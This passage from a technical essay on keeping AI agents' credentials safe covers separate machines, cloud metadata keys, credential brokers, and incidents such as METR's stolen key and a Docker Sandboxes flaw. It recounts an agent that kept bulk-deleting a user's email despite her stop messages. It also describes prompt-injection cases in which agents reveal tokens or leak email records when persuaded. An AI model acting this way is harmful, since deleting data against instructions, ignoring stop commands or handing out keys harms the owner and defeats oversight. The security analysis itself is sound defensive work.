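Restoring a full backup of the laptop is a quick way to set up a new computer, but it also copies the home folder, with its SSH keys, `.env` files and browser profile. Backups of the agent carry a similar risk. Microsoft points out that a backup of OpenClaw's workspace folder saves the agent's working state without its credentials, whereas a backup of the entire `.openclaw` folder includes them. The full backup is easier to restore, but anyone who can read it has the keys. Restoring it after a break-in can also put the stolen keys back on a clean machine.

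Shared and synced folders enlarge D(M) and bring any keys they contain with them. *Your AI Agent Has Read Access to Every File on Your Computer*, from McEachen & Co., describes an OpenClaw setup on a dedicated Mac mini, under a separate user account without administrator rights. OpenClaw's own security audit found only that the firewall was off. But when the writer switched to the agent's account, it could read documents, downloads and OneDrive files in the writer's personal home folder on the same machine. One command to change that folder's permissions fixed the problem.

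The writer isn't a security specialist and never found out why the files were readable, so the case doesn't show that other Macs behave the same way. But it does show that separate accounts don't always protect local files, because the kernel enforces a folder's permissions even when they are permissive. It also shows how personal files get onto a dedicated machine, since the OneDrive files were there only because the writer kept a personal account on it.

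### Keys that work without a copy

A machine can use a key that it doesn't store. An SSH agent, which has nothing to do with AI, is a program that keeps SSH keys in memory and signs with them on request. When the developer connects from the laptop to the second machine, SSH can forward access to this program, so that software on the second machine can request signatures from the laptop. The OpenSSH manual page *ssh_config(5)* warns that an attacker who can bypass file permissions on the remote machine cannot extract the keys but can use them to log in wherever they are valid. In the formula, a forwarded key therefore counts as present on M while the connection is open.

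SSH leaves agent forwarding off by default, but some development tools turn it on. Visual Studio Code's *Sharing Git credentials with your container* explains that the editor's container extension automatically forwards the local SSH agent if one is running. If the developer signs in to the code host with a password or token through a credential helper, the container can reuse that too, with no further setup. DevPod's *Reuse local credentials* describes similar behaviour for Git and Docker credentials, and users can turn it off for Git. These features save developers from pasting keys into every container, and no key file ends up inside. But a developer who chose a container to keep a software agent away from the code-hosting account may have given that agent access by opening the project in the editor.

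Bernat's *Safer SSH agent forwarding* cites a 2019 security incident at the messaging project Matrix that involved unsafe agent forwarding. A jump host is a safer way to reach one server through another because it passes the connection along without gaining use of the SSH agent.

A connection from the laptop can also expose the laptop itself. Many developers edit files on a remote machine with the Remote - SSH extension for Visual Studio Code. Its security note warns that a compromised remote machine could use the connection to run code on the local one, and advises connecting only to machines the user trusts. That advice is hard to follow for someone who set up the second machine because they don't trust what runs there. An attacker who used this route would also be able to reach whatever the laptop can, including the user's photographs and bank session. A plain SSH session with forwarding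 off exposes much less.

### Who gains access in the cloud

A rented cloud machine protects the laptop's files as well as a separate computer on a desk does, and it often costs less up front. But more people and companies may be able to read the agent's secrets.

A cloud provider controls the physical computer and the hypervisor, so in principle it can read a customer's disk and memory. Large providers limit what their staff can do, and some sell virtual machines with encrypted memory that the hypervisor cannot read. For a single developer, a dishonest employee at the provider is probably a smaller worry than a compromised software package. An organisation with secrets that a government or competitor wants may worry more about the provider.

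Administrators of the cloud account are a more practical concern. They can usually change how people log in to an instance, replace its role or copy its disk. In a company, this group may include colleagues who shouldn't be able to read the developer's mail. In a personal account, it includes the developer and anyone who holds a sufficiently powerful key. If the developer rents the agent's machine in the same account that the long-lived cloud key controls, a thief who copies that key from the laptop may be able to get into the machine and take the other two credentials. Renting the machine in a separate account removes this route.

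AgentCore is Amazon's cloud service for running agents. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* found that one permission that looks minor in the customer's cloud account lets an attacker read the credentials of any role that AgentCore uses to run agents. The attacker doesn't have to go through the agent, so the model's refusals can't prevent this.

Anyone with access to a disk snapshot can also read the secrets. A snapshot is a copy of a machine's whole disk at one moment, often made as a backup. Someone with permission to use it can create a new disk from it, attach that disk to a machine they control and open the files as administrator. They don't need a login on the original machine, and its file permissions don't stop them. Encryption helps only if they lack permission to use the decryption key. Snapshots can also outlast the instance, so deleting the agent's machine might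 leave its three keys in storage.

Cloud machines are also easier for strangers to find, because they often have public internet addresses, while a home router normally blocks unsolicited connections to the computers behind it. Twingate's *Deploying OpenClaw (Formerly ClawdBot) Without Exposing Your Infrastructure* reports that Censys, an internet-scanning company, counted more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. It explains that people wanted to use the agent from their phones, which is hard to do safely. That explanation is plausible, although Twingate sells a product for closing such openings.

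### Keys the laptop never had

AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains how programs get short-lived keys on EC2, AWS's service for renting machines. If the instance has a role attached, a program on it can get an access key, a secret key and a session token from the metadata service, a local address that supplies information about the machine. AWS rotates these credentials automatically and makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

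For the developer, temporary keys are better than a copy of the long-lived cloud key. There is no key file to leave in a backup, and a thief who copies the temporary keys and then loses access to the machine can use them only until they expire. Until then, the keys also work elsewhere, since a caller outside the instance must supply the same three values, according to AWS's instructions. An attacker who stays on the machine can request new keys.

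Other software on a cloud instance can also request the credentials that an agent gets from the instance's metadata service. PacketMischief's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023) explains that the service cannot be reached from the internet but answers any caller on the instance. It quotes AWS's warning that anyone with direct access to the instance, and potentially any software running there, can view the metadata. The newer version of the service requires a session token, but a program on the instance can request one. AWS also warns that services that make web requests on a user's behalf, such as proxies, could expose the credentials. An agent's tool for fetching web pages seems to fit that description if it runs on the instance and accepts any address.

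A role can give the new machine access that the laptop lacked. Suppose the employer's standard set-up for cloud machines attaches a role that can read all of the company's storage. The agent can then read all of that storage, most of which the developer never had a key for. Even an instance with no attached role has some credentials. According to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, each instance automatically gets an identity role at launch, and that role's credentials are in the instance metadata whether or not any feature uses them. They identify the instance to certain AWS services, which is a much narrower power than running the cloud account, but the developer should still count them among the agent's credentials.

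AgentCore uses the same design. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside the agent's virtual machine can get the attached role's credentials. AWS advises customers to give the role no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent have. Otherwise, someone could ask the agent to do what they are not allowed to do themselves. In AWS's example, a suitable role can only read and write objects in one named storage bucket.

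In findings published in September 2026, security researchers at BeyondTrust showed that flaws in AWS's programming kit for AgentCore could let an attacker run commands inside an agent's sandbox and take the temporary credentials of any role the customer had attached to it (Smith, *A Package Name Was All It Took*, 2026). AWS had already fixed the problem. Its bulletin, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), tells customers to upgrade to version 1.18.1 or, if they cannot, to keep untrusted and model-generated input away from the affected function.

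The attacker never had to escape the sandbox. The industry analyst Mitch Ashley told Smith that "the sandbox held as it is designed to do." Without a role attached, the sandbox would have exposed only the files and data inside it.

### The case for a separate machine

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance on OpenClaw makes a strong case for separation. Microsoft describes the software as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and considers it unsuitable for an ordinary personal or work computer. This is partly because OpenClaw reads text from strangers and installs skills, which are add-ons containing instructions and code, from a public registry. Attackers had already published malware there, and according to Twingate, researchers found 341 malicious skills. Microsoft expects an agent that browses the web and installs extensions to process something malicious eventually, so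 it prioritizes containment and recovery over prevention.

Microsoft's minimum precautions for anyone who runs OpenClaw anyway are:

1. Run it in a dedicated virtual machine or on a separate physical device that nobody uses for daily work.
2. Give it accounts, tokens and data that exist only for the agent's purpose.
3. Check its saved instructions and state regularly for unexpected changes.
4. Back up its state so that the machine is quick to rebuild.
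5. Reinstall it regularly, and rebuild it at once if it behaves strangely.

The first two precautions depend on each other. Isolation shrinks D(M), but the agent keeps the developer's access to remote services unless it has dedicated credentials. Dedicated credentials don't help much if the agent runs on the developer's laptop, where it can read the developer's own keys from another folder. OpenClaw likewise advises people who need separate gateways to use separate credentials for each.

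A separate machine also makes dedicated credentials easier to manage. On the laptop, the developer would have to find and remove every secret the agent shouldn't see, and would probably miss some. A new machine starts with almost no secrets, and the developer adds only what the agent needs. Twingate makes this argument for cloud instances, which contain only what the user explicitly puts there. After a suspected break-in, the developer has a short list of keys to replace and can wipe the machine without losing anything personal. These benefits disappear if the developer signs in to iCloud or restores a full backup.

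An attacker who compromises the agent gets capabilities as well as the data on the rented server. With the developer's three keys on that server, the attacker can read the mailbox and delete other servers. Twingate overstates the protection when it says that the attacker gets only what is on the server, and later in the same article it acknowledges that a compromise also gives the attacker capabilities. It also incorrectly describes the Mac mini strategy as air-gapping, since an air-gapped computer has no network connection and an agent needs one to read mail.

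Rebuilding the machine does not undo every change an intruder can make. In the attack that Microsoft describes, the intruder keeps control through durable changes such as altered agent tasks, scheduled jobs and new OAuth consents. Wiping the machine removes the first two if they are stored there. The mail service or other provider stores the OAuth consent, so it survives the rebuild and the user has to revoke it there.

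Microsoft's requirement that the agent access only non-sensitive data is the hardest to meet, because much of what people want from an assistant involves their real mail and documents. Microsoft accepts this limitation and suggests that not deploying OpenClaw at all may be the right decision for most environments. That seems too strict for a developer who can confine the agent to one repository and a small cloud account, but reasonable for someone who wants to connect an entire mailbox.

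### METR's stolen key

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a key stolen from a separate machine in March 2026. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal EC2 instance, using an app that an AI had largely written (METR, 2026). The researcher had deliberately put the app on the public internet behind a Google sign-in, but a flaw silently turned the sign-in off and left the app open to anyone for several days. The instance held a METR key for publicly available AI models.

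METR suspects the attacker found the app by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI agents. The attacker asked an agent for its key, and the agent revealed it. They also added their own SSH key so that they could return to the machine. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model developer had given METR for free. At the time, METR could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

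The separation did limit the damage in some ways. METR found no compromise beyond the one key, and it believes the attacker saw no sensitive information. But METR's internal rules probably limited the damage more than the separate instance did. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential data, so the stolen key could not give access to them, no matter where it was stored. In the formula's terms, P(k) contained nothing secret, but it allowed a lot of spending.

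The separate machine also gave the attacker a way in, because METR's key now depended on the security of a personal server and an app that METR had not reviewed. An agent on a laptop, with no public website, would have been much harder for this attacker to find. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on machines it doesn't own, and researchers now need a security review before they deploy a public app.

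METR revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the instance, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop, in case the damage had spread beyond the instance. This was sensible, because an owner who believes two machines are separate still needs to check after an attack. A developer who kept the same three keys on a laptop and an instance would have to replace all three after an attack on the instance, even if the laptop turned out to be clean.

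### A Mac mini with a real inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent with no attacker involved. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and connected it to her email. She told the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a toy inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens earlier text to fit the model's limits, and the agent lost her instruction.

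The agent then began deleting email in bulk. Yue sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued, so she had to run to the Mac mini. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. It is unclear how much email she lost. An AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete them.

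The Mac mini kept the agent away from the files on Yue's other computers, but the email was in a remote account that the agent had permission to change. Running the agent on a separate machine may even have made it harder to stop. People often leave such a machine running at home and control the agent by sending it messages, which doesn't work when the agent ignores them.

Yue's test with the toy inbox was close to what Microsoft recommends, an isolated machine with data whose loss wouldn't matter. Connecting the real inbox left D(M) almost unchanged but greatly enlarged P(k). It also made the failure possible, because the toy inbox had never been large enough to trigger compaction.

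## Letting an agent use a key it cannot read

In the running example, the agent had the same access to remote services on the second machine because the developer copied the keys onto it. The developer could instead keep the keys where the agent cannot read them and have another program make the requests that need them. This is possible because the agent needs only what the code host sends back, such as a list of issues, not the token itself.

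### Why encrypting the secrets file fails

Encrypting the `.env` file protects it from a thief who takes the disk or finds the file in a public repository, since the thief lacks the decryption key. The agent can still get the contents because it runs as the user who decrypts the file. If the developer's deployment command decrypts the cloud key when it starts, the agent can run the same decryption tool and print the key. A passphrase only delays this until the developer next unlocks the file.

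Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) argue in *CapSeal* that a secret is most vulnerable when it is being used. Agents need their secrets often, so encrypting them in storage does not remove the main exposure.

An agent that cannot read a decryption key can still get secrets if it can connect to a program that decrypts them on request. Varlock, a tool for managing developers' secrets, runs such a program in the background, and other programs reach it through a socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Varlock's macOS sandbox stops the agent from reading the key and from connecting to the socket. These are separate restrictions because a rule against reading files does not block connections.

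File permissions have the same weakness. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 keys, and two agents' configuration files were readable by every account on their machines. The company removed the keys from the start-up file and restricted the configuration files to their owner. The restriction keeps other accounts out, but an agent running as the owner can still read the configuration files.

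### Knowing a secret and having it used

A party knows a secret if it can produce a copy of it. It can have the secret used if it can get a program that knows the secret to act with it. An agent with an ordinary shell and a readable token both knows the token and can have it used.

Anyone who knows a bearer token can use it from anywhere until the service stops accepting it. Someone who can use the token but not read it has to send requests through the program that holds it, and that program can refuse a request, record it or shut down.

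SSH agent forwarding lets a program request signatures without having a copy of the key. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, forwards the host's SSH agent into the sandbox if one is running. This is convenient for uploading code, but if a developer starts a sandbox on their laptop, the coding agent may also be able to use the developer's keys to log in to their employer's servers, unless Docker's network rules block those connections.

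The formula for reach needs a small change to cover this. Suppose the agent runs in a virtual machine V on the second computer, and a credential broker outside V holds the three keys. Let U(k) be everything the broker will do with key k when V asks. Then

R(V) = D(V) ∪ U(token) ∪ U(mail grant) ∪ U(cloud key)

Each U(k) is a subset of P(k), because the broker cannot do anything the key does not permit. If the broker forwards every request to the right service without checking it, U(k) = P(k), and the agent can do as much as before. Even then, the access lasts only while something in V can contact the broker. The keys are still within the reach of the second computer, which is outside V, so someone who takes over that computer gets all of P(k).

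### One request through a broker

Suppose the agent wants a list of open issues in a private repository. With a broker like Docker's, the request goes through these steps:

1. The developer gives the broker the code-hosting token and a rule that names the code host's address. Inside V, the variable that would normally contain the token contains a placeholder, a meaningless string.
2. The model asks for a command that lists the issues. The harness runs it in V, and the command builds a request with the placeholder where the token belongs.
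3. The broker intercepts the request on its way out. It checks that the destination matches the rule. A stricter broker also checks the action, for example that the request reads issues and doesn't delete a repository.
4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
5. The code host checks the token and replies. The broker passes the reply to V, and the harness gives the command's output to the model.

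| Step | Model and its provider | Programs in V | Broker | Code host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set-up | Nothing | Placeholder | Real token and rule | Nothing |
| 2. Agent asks | The command | Request with placeholder | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| 3. Broker checks | Nothing new | Nothing new | Whole request, with placeholder | Nothing |
| 4. Broker forwards | Nothing new | Nothing new | Request with real token | Request with real token |
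| 5. Reply returns | The command's output | Whole reply | Whole reply | Its own reply |

Most requests are encrypted, so the broker has to decrypt them before it can change a header. Programs in V must therefore accept the broker's certificate in place of the code host's. The broker can then read all the private code and mail that pass through it, as well as the keys.

When a request comes through the broker, the code host receives a valid token and attributes the request to the developer, just as it would if the agent had held a copy of the token. Only the broker can distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's.

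The table holds only if the token appears only where the service expects it. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* says the company's broker can replace placeholders in a request's headers, its body or both. It recommends replacing them only in headers for most services, because agents often assemble the body from content they are working with. If the broker also replaced placeholders in the body, an attacker could expose the real token by persuading an agent to include the placeholder in a public comment on the code host.

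### Fitting the developer's three keys

The code-hosting token suits this method because the client sends it unchanged. The cloud key does not, because Amazon's tools use it to sign requests, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. Anthropic cites Amazon's signing scheme as an example of what its placeholders do not support. The developer would need a broker that signs the requests, or a cloud role that issues short-lived keys, though the agent could read those keys.

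The mail grant poses a different problem because Anthropic replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests. When a mail program exchanged the refresh token, the new access token would arrive in the sandbox in readable form. The agent would then have a working key to the mailbox without ever having seen the refresh token. The broker has to do the exchange to avoid this. Anthropic can do so for tools connected through MCP, and Docker can for the OAuth sign-ins of some built-in agents. Docker warns that logging in inside a sandbox with a third-party agent leaves the real token there.

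The key's safety also depends on how the broker stores it. Docker normally keeps secrets in the operating system's keychain. On a Linux machine without a keychain, which is common for rented servers, it stores them in a file protected only by permissions. The agent can't open that file from inside the virtual machine, but any program running outside the virtual machine under the developer's account can.

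### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents on its own computers. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explained why the company redesigned it. At first, each container held the harness, the session record and the sandbox where generated code ran. The same container also held the credentials, so an attacker using prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". With the stolen tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without the original restrictions.

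Anthropic split the system into a harness, a sandbox and a separately stored session record. The harness now runs outside the container and calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving text back. Anthropic also considered giving the tokens fewer permissions, but preferred a design that doesn't depend on guessing what a capable model could do with a limited token.

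For tools that use MCP, the credentials are in a vault outside the sandbox. Claude calls a tool through a proxy and supplies a token associated with the session. The proxy uses the token to look up the credentials in the vault, then calls the outside service. Neither Claude nor the harness receives the credentials.

Anthropic later added placeholders for command-line programs, which expect a key in an environment variable (*New in Claude Managed Agents*). OpenAI similarly replaces placeholders with real keys at a network proxy for approved hosts. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes the same approach for agents on Google's Gemini API, where GitHub's command-line program starts with a dummy token and a proxy supplies the real one.

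Anthropic's published measurements of the redesign concern speed. The median wait for a session's first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might not need. These results are a good reason to adopt the design, since security measures often slow a system down, but they don't measure whether an attacker can obtain a credential.

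### Can the sandbox read the Git token?

Anthropic's account of the redesign doesn't make clear whether the agent can read the token it uses with Git, the program that uploads and downloads code. Anthropic wrote that it uses each repository's token to copy the repository into the sandbox and then "wire it into the local git remote". A Git remote is a saved address for the repository. Developers sometimes put a token in that address, where anyone who can read the repository's settings can see it. If Anthropic did the same, the agent could upload code without handling the token, but it could also print the token with a single command.

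At least one outside reader, hi120ki, took the sentence that way. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, hi120ki wrote that the tokens are embedded in the local Git remote and also that code in the sandbox cannot access credentials. These claims can't both be true if the remote contains the actual token.

*Managed Agents*, a detailed reference file, states that the GitHub token never enters the container and that a proxy on Anthropic's side adds it to Git requests after they leave the sandbox. Code in the container therefore can't read the token. The file appears to be Anthropic's own, although the copy is on a third party's server. Anthropic's current documentation doesn't by itself settle whether code in the sandbox can read the token. *Accessing GitHub* says that the service will not repeat the token in its API responses, but this concerns the customer's own programs, not the sandbox.

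So the token is probably unreadable in the sandbox today, and "wire it into the local git remote" probably means pointing the remote at the proxy. Before attaching a token that can write to important code, it would be sensible for a customer to check this by starting a session with a throwaway token and searching the repository's settings and the environment for it.

### OpenClaw's cloud workers

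OpenClaw can run a session's coding work on a temporary cloud machine, called a cloud worker, while the gateway and the credentials stay elsewhere. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the worker has no standing key for a model, GitHub or a cloud provider. It connects back to the gateway with a credential that is created for that piece of work and expires after ten minutes. The gateway stores only a hash of this credential, a fingerprint that cannot be used in its place.

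The worker can ask the gateway only for operations on a fixed list. One of them is running the model, and the gateway sends those requests to the model itself, so the worker needs no model key. The gateway also keeps the full transcript and gives the worker a limited part of it for each turn.

An attacker who took over a worker would therefore find little worth stealing, but could still use the gateway while the connection lasted. For instance, they could run up a bill for model requests unless the gateway limited them. The short lifetime mainly helps after the attacker loses access to the machine.

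This design protects the gateway's keys only from work that runs elsewhere. By default, OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off and runs commands on the gateway's own computer without asking for approval. The agent therefore runs on the same computer as the keys that the design is supposed to keep from cloud workers. OpenClaw's documentation describes the design but gives no test results for it.

### A sidecar and a prototype

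Maiti proposes keeping each agent's keys in a sidecar, a separate container that runs next to the agent's own. To call Anthropic's model, the agent sends the request to a local address. The sidecar adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. It can also limit how often the agent makes requests, where they go and how large they are.

Maiti's abstract describes the sidecar as part of an architecture "developed and deployed" for the nine agents. But a later table lists it under the system the company was migrating to, and the latest version of the running fleet still kept keys in `.env` files with restricted permissions. The company fixed the four most serious audit findings by removing exposed keys and tightening permissions, not with the sidecar. The paper's claim that the sidecar eliminates a whole class of exposures follows from the design, but nobody had yet measured this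 in use.

CapSeal is a working prototype with more detailed checks. The agent opens a session with the broker and requests permission for a particular kind of action. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle, a reference that works only in that session. Each use of the handle includes a sequence number, a random value and a timestamp, so the broker can reject repeated messages.

For web requests, CapSeal checks the method, host, path and size, and then compares the body with a permitted format. It adds the key only after these checks pass, and it removes credentials from the reply. For SSH, the broker runs the approved command itself and verifies the server's identity. Jin and colleagues chose not to forward an SSH agent as Docker does, because it is hard to limit what someone does with the signatures they request.

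*CapSeal* reports results, although its abstract mentions only an "evaluation plan". The tests used scripted scenarios on local servers and compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly.

| Test | Systems with direct secrets | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reveals a web API key | 100% of trials | 0% |
| Agent reveals an SSH key | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised use succeeds | 0% | 0% |
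| Legitimate task succeeds | 100% | 100% |

Only the first row shows a benefit. The result is convincing but unsurprising, because an agent cannot print a key it doesn't have. A leak in every trial suggests the scripts gave the model little chance to refuse, so the figure is probably a poor guide to how often agents leak keys in practice.

The third row concerns a broker's other purpose, stopping an agent from misusing a key. Neither comparison system allowed any misuse, so the test could not show an improvement. The reported confidence interval reaches 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials without a successful attack. The prototype may well prevent misuse, but a useful test would need attacks that succeed without it.

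In a separate speed test, Jin and colleagues found that CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. A model usually takes seconds to answer, so users would not notice the delay. Writing rules for each action is probably a larger burden, and the tests did not cover it.

| Design | What the agent's environment holds | What the broker can check | Evidence |
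|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents | Placeholders, or a connection to a proxy | Destination, and where in the request the key goes | In service; published speed figures |
| OpenClaw cloud workers | A ten-minute credential for the gateway | Which gateway operations the worker requests | Documentation |
| Maiti's sidecar | A local address | Destination, rate and size | Design |
| CapSeal | A handle for one session | Destination, action, format, rate and server identity | Prototype with small tests |

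All four depend on separating the agent from the broker. CapSeal assumes that the operating system keeps the two processes apart and that the attacker has no administrator rights. A separate process under the same account offers little protection, so the agent also needs its own account or a virtual machine.

### The confused deputy

The main objection to brokers is that a misled agent can still ask the broker to do harm. Norm Hardy named this kind of problem in his 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. He described a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder so that it could record usage statistics, and the file of billing records was in the same folder.

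Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Nobody had stolen the compiler's permission. The compiler was a deputy for both the system's owner and the user, and it used the owner's authority to carry out the user's request.

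When an agent uses a broker, there are two deputies. Both act for the developer, but the agent reads instructions from anyone who sends an email, and the broker takes its requests from the agent. Suppose an email persuades the agent to copy private code into a public note on the same code host. The destination is on the approved list and the developer is allowed to post notes, so a broker that checks only the destination adds the token to the request. Docker's built-in rule for GitHub, for example, covers both the addresses for ordinary repository work and the site where users publish snippets of text.

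Maiti's paper offers some indirect evidence of how much harm takes this form. It matches the proposed defences to eleven cases from a two-week study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked live OpenClaw agents. In one case, an agent disclosed 124 email records to someone who wasn't its owner. Maiti claims the architecture directly mitigates nine of the eleven, but does not list the credential sidecar as a defence against any of them. In most of these cases the attackers persuaded agents to misuse access they already had, so hiding the key would not have helped.

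A broker that permitted deletion would also not have prevented two losses that involved no attacker. PocketOS's agent could still have deleted the storage volume, and Summer Yue's agent could still have deleted her email.

Hardy's remedy was to replace names with capabilities, references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file because they had none. CapSeal's handles apply this idea to agents. They help when an agent asks for something outside its task, but less when an attacker uses an email to persuade the agent to misuse a handle it holds legitimately, because the attacker needs no access of their own.

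Defenders of brokers can reply that preventing key theft is still worthwhile. With a broker, METR's agent would have had no model key to reveal when the attacker asked for it. The attacker could still have sent requests through the broker from the machine, but METR could have set a spending limit at the broker and cut off the machine without replacing the key.

A broker can also check and record each use. CapSeal can require extra approval for some actions, and it links its log entries cryptographically so that later changes are detectable. A log can show the developer which messages the agent read and where it sent replies, though it cannot restore a deleted mailbox. This history is hard to reconstruct from the mail service's records if the developer and the agent use the same account.

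How much a broker helps the developer depends on the key. A stolen model key or cloud key is valuable to almost anyone, and a broker with a spending limit removes much of that value. With a mailbox key, an attacker may need only to read and send messages, so a broker helps much less unless it also checks the recipients or limits which mail the agent can read.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A broker can also fail to keep a key secret, which is the protection it is best suited to provide. On 30 November 2026, Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* disclosed a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that could send a developer's real key to an attacker. The researcher Peyton Kennedy found the flaw, and Docker released a fix in version 0.55.0 on the day of the disclosure.

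The flaw involved kits, which are packaged configurations for agents. A kit lists the services whose keys it needs and the domains that should receive those keys. When a developer first runs a third-party kit, Docker asks them to approve this list and saves the answer. Docker says it asks again if a kit requests domains that the saved approval doesn't cover.

According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the broker in the affected versions saved the approved domains but never used them again. When a request arrived, it checked only that the developer had approved some use of that service's key, then took the destination from the kit's current version. An approved kit's author could therefore change the destination in an update without the developer seeing a new prompt. Docker says, in a description reproduced in Intruder's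 *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), that the product recorded approved destinations "but did not enforce them" for third-party kits.

The broker delivered the key to the wrong place, although the key stayed separate from the agent and never entered the virtual machine. The attacker did not need to escape the machine. The second condition of the three-part test for a trust boundary failed because the check depended on a rule that the weaker side could change. The third was met because Docker treated the gap as a defect and fixed it.

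This resembles Hardy's compiler even more closely than prompt injection does. The broker had the developer's authority to use the key, and someone else supplied the name of the destination. This required no persuasion, so a model that refused every suspicious instruction would have made no difference.

Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a dummy key and a test server on his own machine, and The Hacker News reported no known attacks. Thirteen built-in integrations, including those for Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, shared the faulty code, though he tested only Anthropic's. The flaw dates from version 0.43.0, released on 15 September. Stored service keys are available to every sandbox on a machine by default, so one malicious kit could expose a key that the developer also uses for unrelated projects.

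Kennedy rated its severity 6.9 out of 10 on CVSS 4.0, and Docker rated it 5.6 on the same system. The Hacker News attributes the difference to whether the score should include harm to the account behind the stolen key. For the developer it should, because protecting that account is the reason for protecting the key. Docker's score may follow the scoring rules correctly, but it leaves out most of what the developer stands to lose.

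The logs would not have helped much either, because they recorded the connection as allowed without mentioning that the broker had added a key. This weakens the argument that brokers make every use of a key visible, which holds only if the logs record which key went to which destination. A developer who ran changing third-party kits on an affected version can't use these logs to rule out a leak, and would be wise to replace the keys.

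According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026), a Chinese news report, the fix makes the broker restrict a kit to the destinations the developer approved, with separate lists for API keys and OAuth. The broker now treats an approval with no destinations as missing.

Some gaps remain by design. Docker still lets kits written in an older format use their declared keys without any saved approval. Anthropic's vaults have a setting that allows a key to go to any host the sandbox can contact, which Anthropic notes leaves the sandbox's network policy as the only limit. If that policy is also unrestricted, an agent that cannot read the key can still send it to an attacker's server, because the broker adds the key to the request.

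## Limiting what a credential permits

A broker stops the agent from copying the developer's code-hosting token, but the agent can still ask for much of what that token permits. The developer can reduce this by issuing a token with a narrower scope. A credential's scope is the set of actions, resources and amounts it permits. The service enforces the scope, so it restricts a thief with a copy of the token as much as it restricts the agent.

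### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), listed eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege.

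Least privilege is easiest to apply when the job is known in advance. A backup program does the same thing every night, so an administrator can list what it needs. But an agent's next task may not exist yet when the developer creates its token. According to South, approving a flexible agent's access in advance conflicts with least privilege, but asking the user each time could mean thousands of requests, which people start to approve by reflex. Most developers will probably settle for a scope that covers a type of work, which allows more than any single task needs.

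Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is to list what is allowed and refuse everything else. Recent evidence from agents supports it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden shell commands that developers had published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. These lists governed commands rather than credentials, but a token that permits everything except a few named actions would have the same weakness.

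### Five dimensions of scope

A credential can be broad in one respect and narrow in another, so it helps to consider each dimension separately.

| Dimension | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read, change, delete and administer | Read issues and change code |
| Resource | All the developer's repositories | One repository |
| Amount | No limit on spending or requests | $20 a month |
| Time | Until someone revokes it | One hour |
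| Acting party | The developer, or anyone with a copy | The agent, on the developer's behalf |

A request should succeed only if it is within the limit on every dimension. The service can check four dimensions using only the request, the credential and the clock. To check the amount, it also needs a running total of earlier requests. If that total is out of date, the service will accept requests it should have refused.

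Combining several permissions in one token can grant more than the agent needs. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), explain that a program which requests several scopes for several services is asking for every scope at every service. In mathematical terms, it asks for the Cartesian product of the two sets:

requested rights = scopes × services

Suppose an agent needs to read from a document store and write to a code host. A single token with both scopes at both services carries four rights, including the right to change the documents. Two separate tokens, one for each task, carry only the two rights the agent needs. With three scopes and four services, a single token would carry twelve rights.

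### Setting scope in practice

In OAuth, a scope is a short string that stands for one of the permissions on the consent page. Gmail has separate scopes for reading mail, sending mail and full access, but none of them limits a program to one folder or one sender. A developer who wants an agent to see only invoices has to forward them to another mailbox.

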